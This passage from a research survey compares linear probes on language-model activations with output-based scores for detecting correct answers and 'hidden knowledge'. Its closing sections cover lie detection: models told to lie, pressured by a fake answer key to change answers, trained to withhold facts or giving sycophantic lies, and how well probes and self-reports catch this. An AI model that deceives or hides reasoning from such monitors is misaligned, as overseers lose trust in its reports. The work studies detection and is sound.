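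The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state after the question and answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, so the model could probably answer nearly all of them. For each question, the greedy answer served as the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled from the same model served as the incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues chose these questions so that the probe would learn the difference between right and wrong answers. If they had included many questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned only to recognise those questions.

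The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every model and relation, 12 comparisons in all, and every difference was statistically significant. Its average lead over the best external score was 40%. This is a relative figure, like a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, so it isn't comparable with Li and colleagues' 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Since K can't exceed 1, a 57% lead means that the K of Gemma's best external score was around 0.64 or lower on a typical relation, not far above guessing.

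P(True) was the best external score in all 12 comparisons, and it is the reason Llama's gap is small. A study that compared the probe only with the two likelihood scores would have reported much more hidden knowledge in Llama.

### Right answers that the model never wrote

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers then added the correct answer, and on 9% of all questions, or about one in six of that 56%, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Under stricter conditions, which also require the model to give the correct answer a likelihood below 0.01, the share is 7.2%.

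A probe that tracked likelihood could not have done this, since the added answers were extremely unlikely. But the probe could also have relied on how tidy an answer looked. In its training data, the correct examples all matched the dataset's own answers, so they were tidy names, while the wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more common. The added answers were also tidy names. Adding a tidy but wrong name that the model had never written would show how much tidiness helped the probe.

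The result also doesn't show that the output probabilities lack this information. Gekhman and colleagues compared K* with and without the added answer for the probe and for answer likelihood, but not for P(True). An answer that a model never writes can still get a high P(True). Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet that answer ties with "BMW Group" for the highest P(True).

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer a reason why a model may be able to judge an answer it cannot produce. They trained eight open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They gave the models only statements of each fact, then tested whether they could produce the answer and judge a proposed one. In every family, the models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts,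 their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

For a fact with little coverage in the training data, a model could therefore stay able to accept the right answer but not write it. Both behaviors are visible in the model's outputs, so this accounts for some of the missing answers without hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense. It also helps explain why P(True) beat answer likelihood throughout their study.

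Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest improved average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% for the greedy answer to 23.7%. Choosing the answer with the highest likelihood gave 22.3%, and the published comparison has no result for P(True). Choosing a correct answer whenever one was sampled would have given 44.3%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point from the probe, probably because K averages over all the pairs, while choosing an answer depends only on which one scores highest.

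### Has the probe beaten every external score?

Hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat all external scores, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but dropped this score because it performed poorly. The probe's K is a lower bound on how well the model ranks answers internally, and the K for P(True) is a lower bound on how well it ranks them externally. A better prompt could raise the K for P(True), so the true gap could be smaller than 40%, or absent.

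Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing of each question to limit computation, although their definition averages over phrasings. They also did not optimise their prompts for sampling answers, and they write that a careful instruction might do much better.

Gemma's prompts are a particular concern. Gemma has no system prompt (a separate slot for general instructions), so the researchers first tried joining those instructions to the question. This worked too poorly for sampling answers, so they wrote a new prompt for sampling but used the joined version for P(True). A weak prompt might explain part of Gemma's 57%, though nobody has tested this.

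Read literally, the definition may also be too strict for any last-layer probe to meet. A classifier trained on the logits of all the tokens, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, uses only outputs, so it would count as an external score, and it could match a linear probe on that layer. Only information that earlier layers contain and the last layer has lost would remain hidden. In practice, Gekhman and colleagues mean only that the probe beats commonly computed scores.

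Three of the same researchers have since raised the possibility that some apparent hidden knowledge isn't hidden. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia using only the models' outputs. It counts a model as having encoded a fact if the model can complete the original passage, or answer a question placed after it, in most of eight attempts. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four differently worded questions without the passage. Two of these ask for the fact in reverse, for instance which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

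GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

Their study had no probe, so it can't show how much of the 40% gap would remain with better prompts. Their test of encoding also supplies about 100 words of the source text, which nobody asking an ordinary question would have. But the study does show that a model's answer to a plain question can reveal much less than its outputs under other conditions.

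The training labels are another advantage for the probe, since P(True) and the likelihood scores used none.

### Why a threshold can't explain this gap

Villuri and colleagues conclude from their logic task that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, and was missed because the threshold was badly placed. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure, K, doesn't use one.

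To see what K does and doesn't remove, suppose the logit difference behind P(True) is a sum of three parts:

logit difference = evidence that the answer is true + lean for this question + lean for this answer

K compares answers to the same question, so the lean for the question cancels, even if its size varies between questions. The lean for the answer doesn't cancel. Suppose the evidence contributes +1 for "Volvo Buses" and −1 for "BMW", the question adds 3 to both, and "BMW" gets another 2.5 because the name is familiar. The totals are 4 and 4.5, so the wrong answer scores higher, and it would still be ahead by 0.5 without the question's 3.

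In the Volvo example, P(True) would accept four of the six answers at the default threshold of 0.5, and two of those are wrong. No other threshold classifies more than four of the six answers correctly. The probe's highest score is 0.465, so at 0.5 it would reject every answer, including the correct ones, but any threshold between 0.065 and 0.080 classifies all six correctly. The default threshold is misplaced for the probe, but K doesn't depend on where the threshold is placed for either score.

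The two studies can both be right, since a misplaced threshold spoils printed verdicts, which Gekhman and colleagues didn't use. The fair comparison is how much each probe improved on rankings based on the model's outputs. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the logic task, the probe improved on the logit difference by less than 1%. For Llama-3-8B on factual questions, it improved K by 14%. The measures differ, and so do the tasks. The logic prompt contains all the information needed, while the factual questions depend on memory of obscure facts. Miscalibration could still be part of the explanation if it varies from answer to answer, but adjusting one number wouldn't correct it. One could measure how much the model favours each answer regardless of the question and subtract that, but Gekhman and colleagues' three scores include no such correction.

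### What a model chooses in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions offer another way to look for the gap, since the prompt already contains the correct answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, both from the hidden state just before the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the model's own choices, in percent, and how many percentage points higher the probe for the correct option scored.

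| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B, own choice | Probe's lead | Llama 3.1 8B, own choice | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 19.6 |
| BBQ, questions about age | 83.2 | 9.3 | 59.9 | 29.3 |
| BBQ, questions about religion | 79.6 | 0.7 | 67.6 | 10.6 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | 2.6 | 58.6 | 3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8 | 0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
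| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2 | 0.2 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.2 |

The probe has almost no lead on most knowledge benchmarks, which seems to conflict with the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. The most likely reasons are that the benchmarks cover better-known facts and only require the model to recognise the right option. Gekhman and colleagues' candidate answers were also harder to tell apart, because the model had generated the wrong ones itself.

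The probe's large leads are on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which tests for social bias. In about half of the BBQ questions, the passage doesn't give enough information, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38–51%. Park and colleagues suggest that models tend to give a definite answer even when their hidden states favour abstaining.

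Unlike K, these comparisons depend on which option scores highest, so consistently scoring one kind of option too low can reduce the model's accuracy. If Llama always scores "undetermined" somewhat too low, adding a constant to that score would correct many answers without a probe. Park and colleagues didn't test this correction, so some of the lead on BBQ may come from this bias, which is the multiple-choice version of a misplaced threshold. The TruthfulQA lead may come partly from the negation cue described earlier.

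Park and colleagues also altered the hidden states as the models answered. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change that gives the probe for the model's choice the same scores as the probe for the correct answer. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to its probe's 76.3%. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, while its probe reached 80.1%.

The gains show that later layers use the altered signal. They are weaker evidence that the model already had the answer and failed to use it, because the method copies in the prediction of a probe trained on labelled answers to the same benchmark. Probes trained on one benchmark often gave little help on others, although TruthfulQA probes helped on BBQ's questions about age. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

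### Later tests

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers searched OLMo 2's public training data for people, places and things, and wrote four-option questions about some that appear only once. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% of these correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and a linear probe for correctness scored 84.3. At 32 billion parameters, the probe again scored 84.3, but the model's accuracy rose to 68.2%.

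Ye and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retrieve rare facts that shrinks as models grow. They also warn that the two measures aren't comparable in absolute terms. On questions about events after the model's release, the probe's score fell as low as 49, which suggests that guessing scores about 50 on its scale. Much of the 31-point gap at 7 billion parameters could therefore come from comparing a two-way test with a four-way one. Five worked examples raised the smaller model's accuracy on the rare items to 63.3%. The study supports the idea that models' outputs reflect less knowledge of obscure facts than their activations do, but it doesn't test hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because it doesn't rank answers to the same question.

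Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, asked whether the information a probe finds is specific to the model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Over whole test sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well. The three models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's hidden states could help predict whether another would answer correctly.

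On only the questions where the two models differed, a model's own states gave the probes an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics. The factual advantage was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. It grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves something from its own memory. Because these probes judged questions before any answer existed, much of what they detected was probably question difficulty, which K is designed to exclude.

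However, K doesn't exclude cues in the answers themselves. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that had to choose one of four answers a model had written to the same question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most sets of four included an answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. On new samples in which every answer was readable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions, against about 21 expected by chance, but the surface features still did about as well.

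Gekhman and colleagues' answers are short and mostly names, so they leave less room for such cues. But the study doesn't compare the probe with a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. That would show how much of the probe's K comes from the form of the names.

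## Whether the probe's lead comes from its training labels

The probe that beat P(True) on obscure facts was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used no labels. Many of the reported leads come from similarly unequal comparisons. Researchers can measure how much the labels matter by also using them to improve the model's own answers, or by testing the probe on data unlike its training data.

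### What labels can teach

For facts that aren't in its training data, such as where Agadir is, a probe has to get the information from the model's activations. But it does learn from labels what a dataset counts as true. For example, someone marking answers to "Who was the first US president?" has to decide whether "Washington" is enough, and a few thousand marked answers convey such decisions better than the word "correct" in a prompt. The probe also learns from labels which direction in the activations to use, and it can pick up accidental patterns, such as the long false answers in HaluEval QA.

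A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 statements, so its accuracy on its training statements means little. Accuracy on held-out statements from the same dataset means more, but those statements usually share the training statements' accidental patterns.

The table compares a probe with several ways of using labels alongside the model's own answers. Fine-tuning here means training the model itself further to judge whether answers are correct.

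| Use of the labels | Numbers fitted | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold for one of the model's scores | 1 | A misplaced cut-off |
| Put worked examples in the prompt | 0 | The answer format, the cut-off and some misreadings of the task |
| Train a classifier on several output scores | A few or more | The weight given to each score |
| Train a linear probe | About 4,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters | The direction to read in the activations |
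| Fine-tune the model | Millions to billions | How the model computes its answer |

Only fine-tuning gives the model's answers more freedom to use the labels than a probe has, so it is the strictest of these comparisons.

### Four uses of labels on one model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried four of these five methods on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 kinds of task, and tested on eight of them. In their easiest setting, every method could use labels from the dataset it was tested on.

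The threshold method accepts an answer if its likelihood exceeds a cut-off fitted on labelled answers. Self-evaluation shows the model some worked examples, then asks whether the answer is correct. The linear probes use the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Accuracy on the eight test datasets |
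|---|---|
| Answer likelihood with a fitted threshold | 67.5 |
| Self-evaluation with worked examples | 68.7 |
| Mean-difference probe | 71.6 |
| Logistic regression probe | 79.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 85.2 |

The logistic regression probe leads self-evaluation by an average of 10.4 points, but nearly two-thirds of that comes from two datasets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The probe got 90% and 96% right on these, while self-evaluation got 67% and 66%. On the other six datasets, the lead averages 5.0 points. The fine-tuned model's scores on the summaries, 96% and 99%, seem too high for a 7-billion-parameter model that is only checking facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues had language models write the false texts for many of their text-generation datasets, so the false summaries may have had a recognisable style.

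The order of the methods also varies by dataset. The likelihood threshold, which has only one fitted number, beat the logistic regression probe on two of the eight. On CoPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the threshold got 88.5% right and the probe 75.0%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the threshold got 85.2% and the probe 82.8%.

### Worked examples on a stronger model

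LLaMA-2, released in 2023, may be too weak to make good use of worked examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared prompts and probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of their four tasks are unrelated to truth: detecting harassment, detecting violent content and judging whether a film review is positive. The fourth uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4o tends to get them wrong.

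GPT-4o answered each question five times, and a language model marked the answers against a key. The researchers kept only the questions where all five answers were right or all five were wrong. They used about 8,000 question-answer pairs for training and 2,030 for testing, with no question in both sets. They scored the zero-shot baseline by the AUROC of the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", so a badly chosen threshold could not lower its score.

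On SimpleQA, every kind of probe tested was substantially better than this baseline. Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't help on any task, and it tended to worsen detection of harassment and violence. This is less surprising given that such examples mostly move the threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC.

All five answers to a question had the same label, so a probe could have done well by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o can answer. Gekhman and colleagues' measure, K, can't be computed on this dataset because no question has both right and wrong answers. The SimpleQA result therefore shows that the probe is a better detector of GPT-4o's errors, but it is weak evidence that the activations contain information about a particular answer.

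Tillman and Mossing's most data-efficient method added the yes-or-no question after the text and trained a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. This beat a probe on the text alone, especially when labels were scarce, and worked about as well as other probes when labels were plentiful. A probe can therefore use a question's wording as well as labels, which makes it harder to separate probing the model from asking it.

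The researchers note that they put little effort into the zero-shot prompts, did not let the model reason before answering and did not compare their methods with fine-tuning. They mention informally that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harmful content. No similar result is known for SimpleQA.

### Classifiers trained on output scores

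Tillman and Mossing also trained a second classifier on two numbers, the score from the prompted probe and the model's logit difference. It did only about as well as the better of the two alone. But on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the weighted averages described earlier beat the probe alone in four cases out of six. One possible reason is that Tillman and Mossing's probe used activations from the same prompt as the logit difference, so the logit difference had less information to add.

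Other output scores may contain more. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict whether Qwen3.5-9B's own answers were correct. The training data were about 30,000 questions that require combining several facts. The classifiers could use four kinds of signal:

- the hidden states at layer 17;
- five numbers per token from the output probabilities, such as the probability of the token the model wrote and the gap between the two likeliest tokens;
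- how much each part of each layer contributed to the result;
- where the model's attention went.

Only the second kind consists of output scores. A classifier using just those scores did much worse than one using just the hidden states. But a classifier that combined everything except the hidden states had almost the same AUROC as the hidden-state classifier on new questions from the training datasets. The table also shows results on three datasets of simpler questions that the classifiers were not trained on. The last row gives each column's best score among methods that need no labels and instead compare the answer with ten others sampled from the model.

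| Method | Training datasets, new questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The three other signals | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Best combination of all four | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Best sampling method, no labels | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.921 |

When classifiers are trained with the same labels, those that use hidden states beat those that use the other signals by 0.002 on familiar datasets and by 0.017 to 0.041 on new ones. If this lead came only from learning patterns specific to the training data, it should have shrunk on new datasets instead of growing. However, the classifiers are small convolutional networks rather than linear probes, and two of the other signals also come from inside the model.

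The sampling methods are a more serious challenge because they use no labels and still beat the hidden-state classifier on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The comparison is fair because they score the model's own answer, unlike the sampling baselines in Aiersilan's study, which could not distinguish a supplied true answer from a false one. Picking the best method for each dataset does make them look slightly better than they are. Liu, Tang and Tung point out that Qwen answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and that agreement between samples is a good sign of correctness when the model usually knows the answer.

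The results changed when the model received relevant passages along with the question. The hidden-state classifier then scored 0.880 on Natural Questions and 0.910 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.702 and 0.895 for the best sampling method. Liu, Tang and Tung also trained classifiers on the text alone, which came within a few points of the combined detector on familiar datasets but fell well behind on the hardest new ones, much as the text-only scores in *How High Is 0.6?* did under transfer.

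### Fine-tuning the model on the same labels

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) directly compared probes with fine-tuned models. They used LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. Each model answered questions from 16 datasets, and the researchers trained on about 20,000 of the graded answers. They tested on MMLU, both in its original multiple-choice form and in an open-ended version where the model writes the answer itself.

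Their probe was a small neural network that read the last layer. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. In the best version, the prompt asked whether the proposed answer was correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and LoRA trained the model to choose the right label. An extra penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original predictions. The penalty raised the average AUROC over the six models only from 0.702 to 0.716, but cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 29.9% to 10.8%.

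On multiple-choice questions, the probe beat the baselines that used no training. On open-ended questions, only fine-tuning did well. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to beat the simpler baselines, and gains slowed after about 5,000. The weakest fine-tuned model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, judged answers much better than any model that was only prompted, including the newer LLaMA-3 models.

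A thousand labels can't teach a model the contents of 57 academic subjects, so the fine-tuned models must have been using information they already had. Fine-tuning therefore supports the idea that a model's default answers don't fully reflect the information it has. But it counts against the further idea that only a classifier on the activations can extract that information, because after a small adjustment the model's output reflected more of it than the probe found.

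Kapoor and colleagues checked how much of this came from recognising hard questions. They kept the labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect answer options, so that only the question could help predict the label. The model fine-tuned on these data did about as well as the probe had on the real answers, but much worse than the model fine-tuned on real answers. A classifier trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate model produces to summarise a text) also matched the probe on open-ended questions.

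These results suggest that the probe had learned mostly which questions are hard, but they may not apply to probes in general. Kapoor and colleagues' probe used only the last layer, while Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three-quarters of the way through GPT-4o. A probe trained on the best of the middle layers would probably have come closer to the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning also generalized better across question formats. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions worked well on open-ended ones, whereas a probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not. The fine-tuned model even beat a probe trained on open-ended questions.

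### Testing the probe on other datasets

A probe that has learned only patterns specific to its training dataset should lose its lead on other datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA did lose their lead elsewhere. In the table, the second column of scores shows how these probes did on the eight test datasets, and the third shows probes trained on 41 datasets from 14 other kinds of task. In the third column, self-evaluation and the likelihood threshold also used labelled data from other tasks. All figures are accuracies in percent for the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

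| Method | TruthfulQA only, tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA only, tested on the eight datasets | 41 datasets, tested on the eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with a fitted threshold | 56.0 | not reported | 60.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Mean-difference probe | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |

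On TruthfulQA, the logistic regression probe leads self-evaluation by 19 points, but on the other datasets it trails by 9 and is barely above chance. The TruthfulQA result alone would suggest that the model has a great deal of knowledge that its self-evaluations don't reflect. The probe could have learned to rely on, for example, the negation cue in TruthfulQA's answers, described earlier. The fine-tuned model also lost 23 points on the other datasets, compared with 28 for the logistic regression probe and 26 for the mean-difference probe, so the main cause seems to be the narrow labels rather than probing itself.

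After training on 41 datasets that include none of the kinds of task in the test, the mean-difference probe still leads self-evaluation by 5.7 points and the logistic regression probe by 4.5. The logistic regression probe's lead was 10.4 points when it was trained on labels from the test datasets. Its accuracy fell most on the XSum summaries, from 90.2% to 64.0%, which is below self-evaluation's 67.0%. The overall lead that remains can't come from patterns specific to the test datasets.

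A style shared by machine-written false answers in many datasets could still help a probe transfer, but it doesn't seem to explain the mean-difference probe's lead. The probe led self-evaluation by more on the four multiple-choice test sets, whose wrong answers came with the data (71.5% to 64.6% on average), than on the other four (69.4% to 64.9%).

The probe's lead depends heavily on the model. On the base version of Mistral-7B, the mean-difference probe scored 77.1% and the better baseline 64.3%. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, the same probe scored 73.9%, only 1.2 points more than self-evaluation, and the logistic regression probe did no better than self-evaluation. The larger chat model was better at answering the question. Its self-evaluation scored 83.5% on CoPA, compared with 54.5% for the smaller model. The smaller model's score may reflect a badly placed threshold,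 because Liu, Chen and colleagues gave self-evaluation worked examples but did not fit a threshold for it.

The variety of the labels mattered much more than their number. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added more kinds of task, but ten training items per dataset worked about as well as 800. The researchers also used labelled validation items to choose which attention heads to read. Ten training items per dataset could hardly have taught the probe much about the test datasets, and probably only identified a direction along which the model already separated correct from incorrect answers.

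The fine-tuned model transferred worse than the probe when it had labels from only one kind of task, but did much better with labels from all 14. Fine-tuning also seems to have strengthened the separation that the probe was using. When the researchers applied the logistic regression probe from the original model to the fine-tuned one without retraining it, its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%.

In other studies, probes transfer between some kinds of data but not others. Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple factual statements could also judge answers from MMLU and TriviaQA. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together produced a probe that worked on every dataset, so the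 activations did contain a usable direction that training on narrower labels had not found.

The prompt can also determine whether a probe transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on arithmetic and tested them on recalled facts. With no instruction in the prompt, a probe from one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96, while a probe from another transferred only weakly. When the prompt asked the model to judge the statement, the first probe averaged 1.0 and the second 0.96. On harder tasks, the activations of true and false statements were too mixed for the probes to transfer under any prompt.

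In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on general trivia to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes beat both the model's stated confidence and baselines with no access to the activations, and this lead held on other knowledge datasets. However, the probes predict only how likely the model is to get a question right.

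### Rewording the statements

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested how well probes and P(True) work when the text of a statement changes but the facts don't. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their labels. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, and fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A more negative slope means that the method gets worse faster as perplexity rises.

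On Azaria and Mitchell's statements with Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) degraded more than the probes did. Its slope was −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for a larger neural-network probe.

The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained new ones on each reworded version, while P(True) had only the six worked examples in its prompt. Retraining makes sense for their question, which was whether true and false statements remained separable inside the model. But a developer who trained a probe once would not have labels for strangely worded statements that came up later, and the probe might do much worse on them than these slopes suggest.

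Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe failed on statements containing "not" when trained only on positive ones. After training on negated statements, it did about as well on them as on the positive ones. The activations already contained the information needed, but the probe had not learned to use it from the original labels.

The probe's advantage over P(True) may also depend on the model's size. The neural-network probe had its steepest slope, −1.53, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while P(True) became slightly more robust as models grew. When the wording is unusual, asking a larger model could therefore be more reliable than using a probe, even one with fresh labels.

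### When the training data mislead

Training labels specify which feature a probe should learn, and without them it may learn a different one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes with different amounts of supervision on Llama 3.1 models that had no chat training. They ran each claim through the model twice, once followed by a positive answer such as "True" and once by a negative one. They subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group, so the remaining difference between a claim's two versions should mostly reflect whether the answer was right. They then scored each claim by the difference between its two versions.

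Their simplest probe had random weights, which can work to some extent because any direction is likely to pick up a little of the remaining difference. Unsupervised probes looked for structure without using labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds weights that give the two versions confident and opposite scores, and another method uses the direction in which the pairs vary most. For both the random and the unsupervised probes, the researchers used labels only to decide which end of the scale meant "true". An easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled number comparisons, the "larger than" statements of Marks and Tegmark. A fully supervised probe learned from the correct labels for the task and showed what was achievable. The prompting methods covered a similar range of supervision, from no examples to correctly labelled ones.

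In one test, the model judged which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was better, and the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured the answer of one solution, chosen at random. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods, both prompts and probes, by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the model represents the professor's view more prominently than the other features.

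A more worrying result came from a dataset of political statements, each with unrelated labels for whether it was factually correct and whether it was left-wing. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method without labels for the task gave verdicts that matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. Only combinations of several unsupervised probes avoided this. A fair comparison on such data would have to give the prompt and the probe the same labels, since neither finds truth reliably without them.

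However, labels from an unrelated task can be useful. The researchers asked models to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, with unlabelled training data that were 99% or 100% safe. None of the unsupervised methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons got 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Number comparisons contain no information about malicious commands, so the larger model's probe can't have learned to recognise them from its labels. It probably learned to detect when the answer at the end of a prompt was right.

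The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. A good method should give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Here G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the opinions. If the two sets have the same distribution, the result is 0.5. If they have equal averages but the variance is 0.16 for the mathematics scores and 0.01 for the opinion scores, the result is 0.08/0.085, or 0.94.

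Every method without labels for the task scored below 0.6, including some whose AUROC on the mathematics was above 0.8. These methods' confidence scores were about the same for opinions as for sums. A supervised probe did well after the researchers trained it to score opinions at 0.5, much as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class probe had learned from labelled examples when to output "neither".

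## When a model is led to say something false

Canavan and colleagues lowered the accuracy of both prompts and probes by mentioning a professor's opinion. Other researchers make a model give false answers to questions it otherwise gets right. They tell it to lie, give it a role with false beliefs, pressure it to change its answer, or train it to withhold facts. A probe should help most in these cases, because the model's answer is wrong but its activations may still contain the right one.

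### A fair baseline

A model's false answers are a poor baseline for a probe. If a prompt tells a model to answer every yes-no question wrongly and the model complies, its accuracy is 0%, 50 points below random guessing. A probe's lead over such answers shows mainly that the model followed its instructions.

A fairer baseline is the same model's answer in a neutral context, without the instruction, role or pressure. However, some of the studies below keep only questions that the model answers correctly, or always in the same way, in a neutral context. No probe can beat this baseline on those questions, because the neutral answer is either correct by construction or the standard for deciding which answers the model has changed. A probe is useful there only if nobody can restore the neutral context, for instance because training built the behaviour into the model's weights.

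The other fair baseline leaves the context unchanged and asks the model to judge the answer it just gave. Its reply may be as false as the answer, but the probabilities behind the reply may still separate false answers from true ones, as they did on the logic task. If a probe could separate them when these probabilities could not, this would be the case that Villuri and colleagues call concealed.

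### Exam questions under pressure

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) compared probes with this second baseline in *Telling FIBS*. They asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU in a neutral setting and kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten attempts. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, that pushed the model towards another letter. They sampled up to 16 answers to each hinted prompt and collected pairs, with one answer that kept the model's neutral choice and one that abandoned it. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. They discarded answers that mentioned the key and removed the model's reasoning.

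The detectors then had to tell the abandoned answers from the kept ones. For the baseline, the researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. They then computed the self-report logit, which is the log probability of the reply that admits the change minus that of the reply that denies it. For the probes, they filled in the reply to the follow-up question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and took the difference between the probe's two scores.

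Their strongest probes were nonlinear. One was a small transformer that read six layers at every token of the last user and assistant turns. The training data were about 163,000 conversations, each labelled by whether its last reply contradicted something already established.

In the Qwen3.5 family, the transformer probe and the self-report logit both had near-perfect AUROCs on models with at least 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the logit on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and on the two smaller Nemotron-3 models, Nano and Super. Linear probes, one per layer with their scores averaged, consistently did worse than the transformer probe.

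The probe's lead on the smallest models would be hard to use. The researchers set each threshold so that 5% of honest conversations from the training collection would score above it. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 Nano, the transformer probe and a similar one flagged 20–97% of the honest answers. On most larger models, the transformer probe flagged 53–97% of the false answers and at most 7% of the honest ones. The linear probes flagged at most 42% of the false answers on any model.

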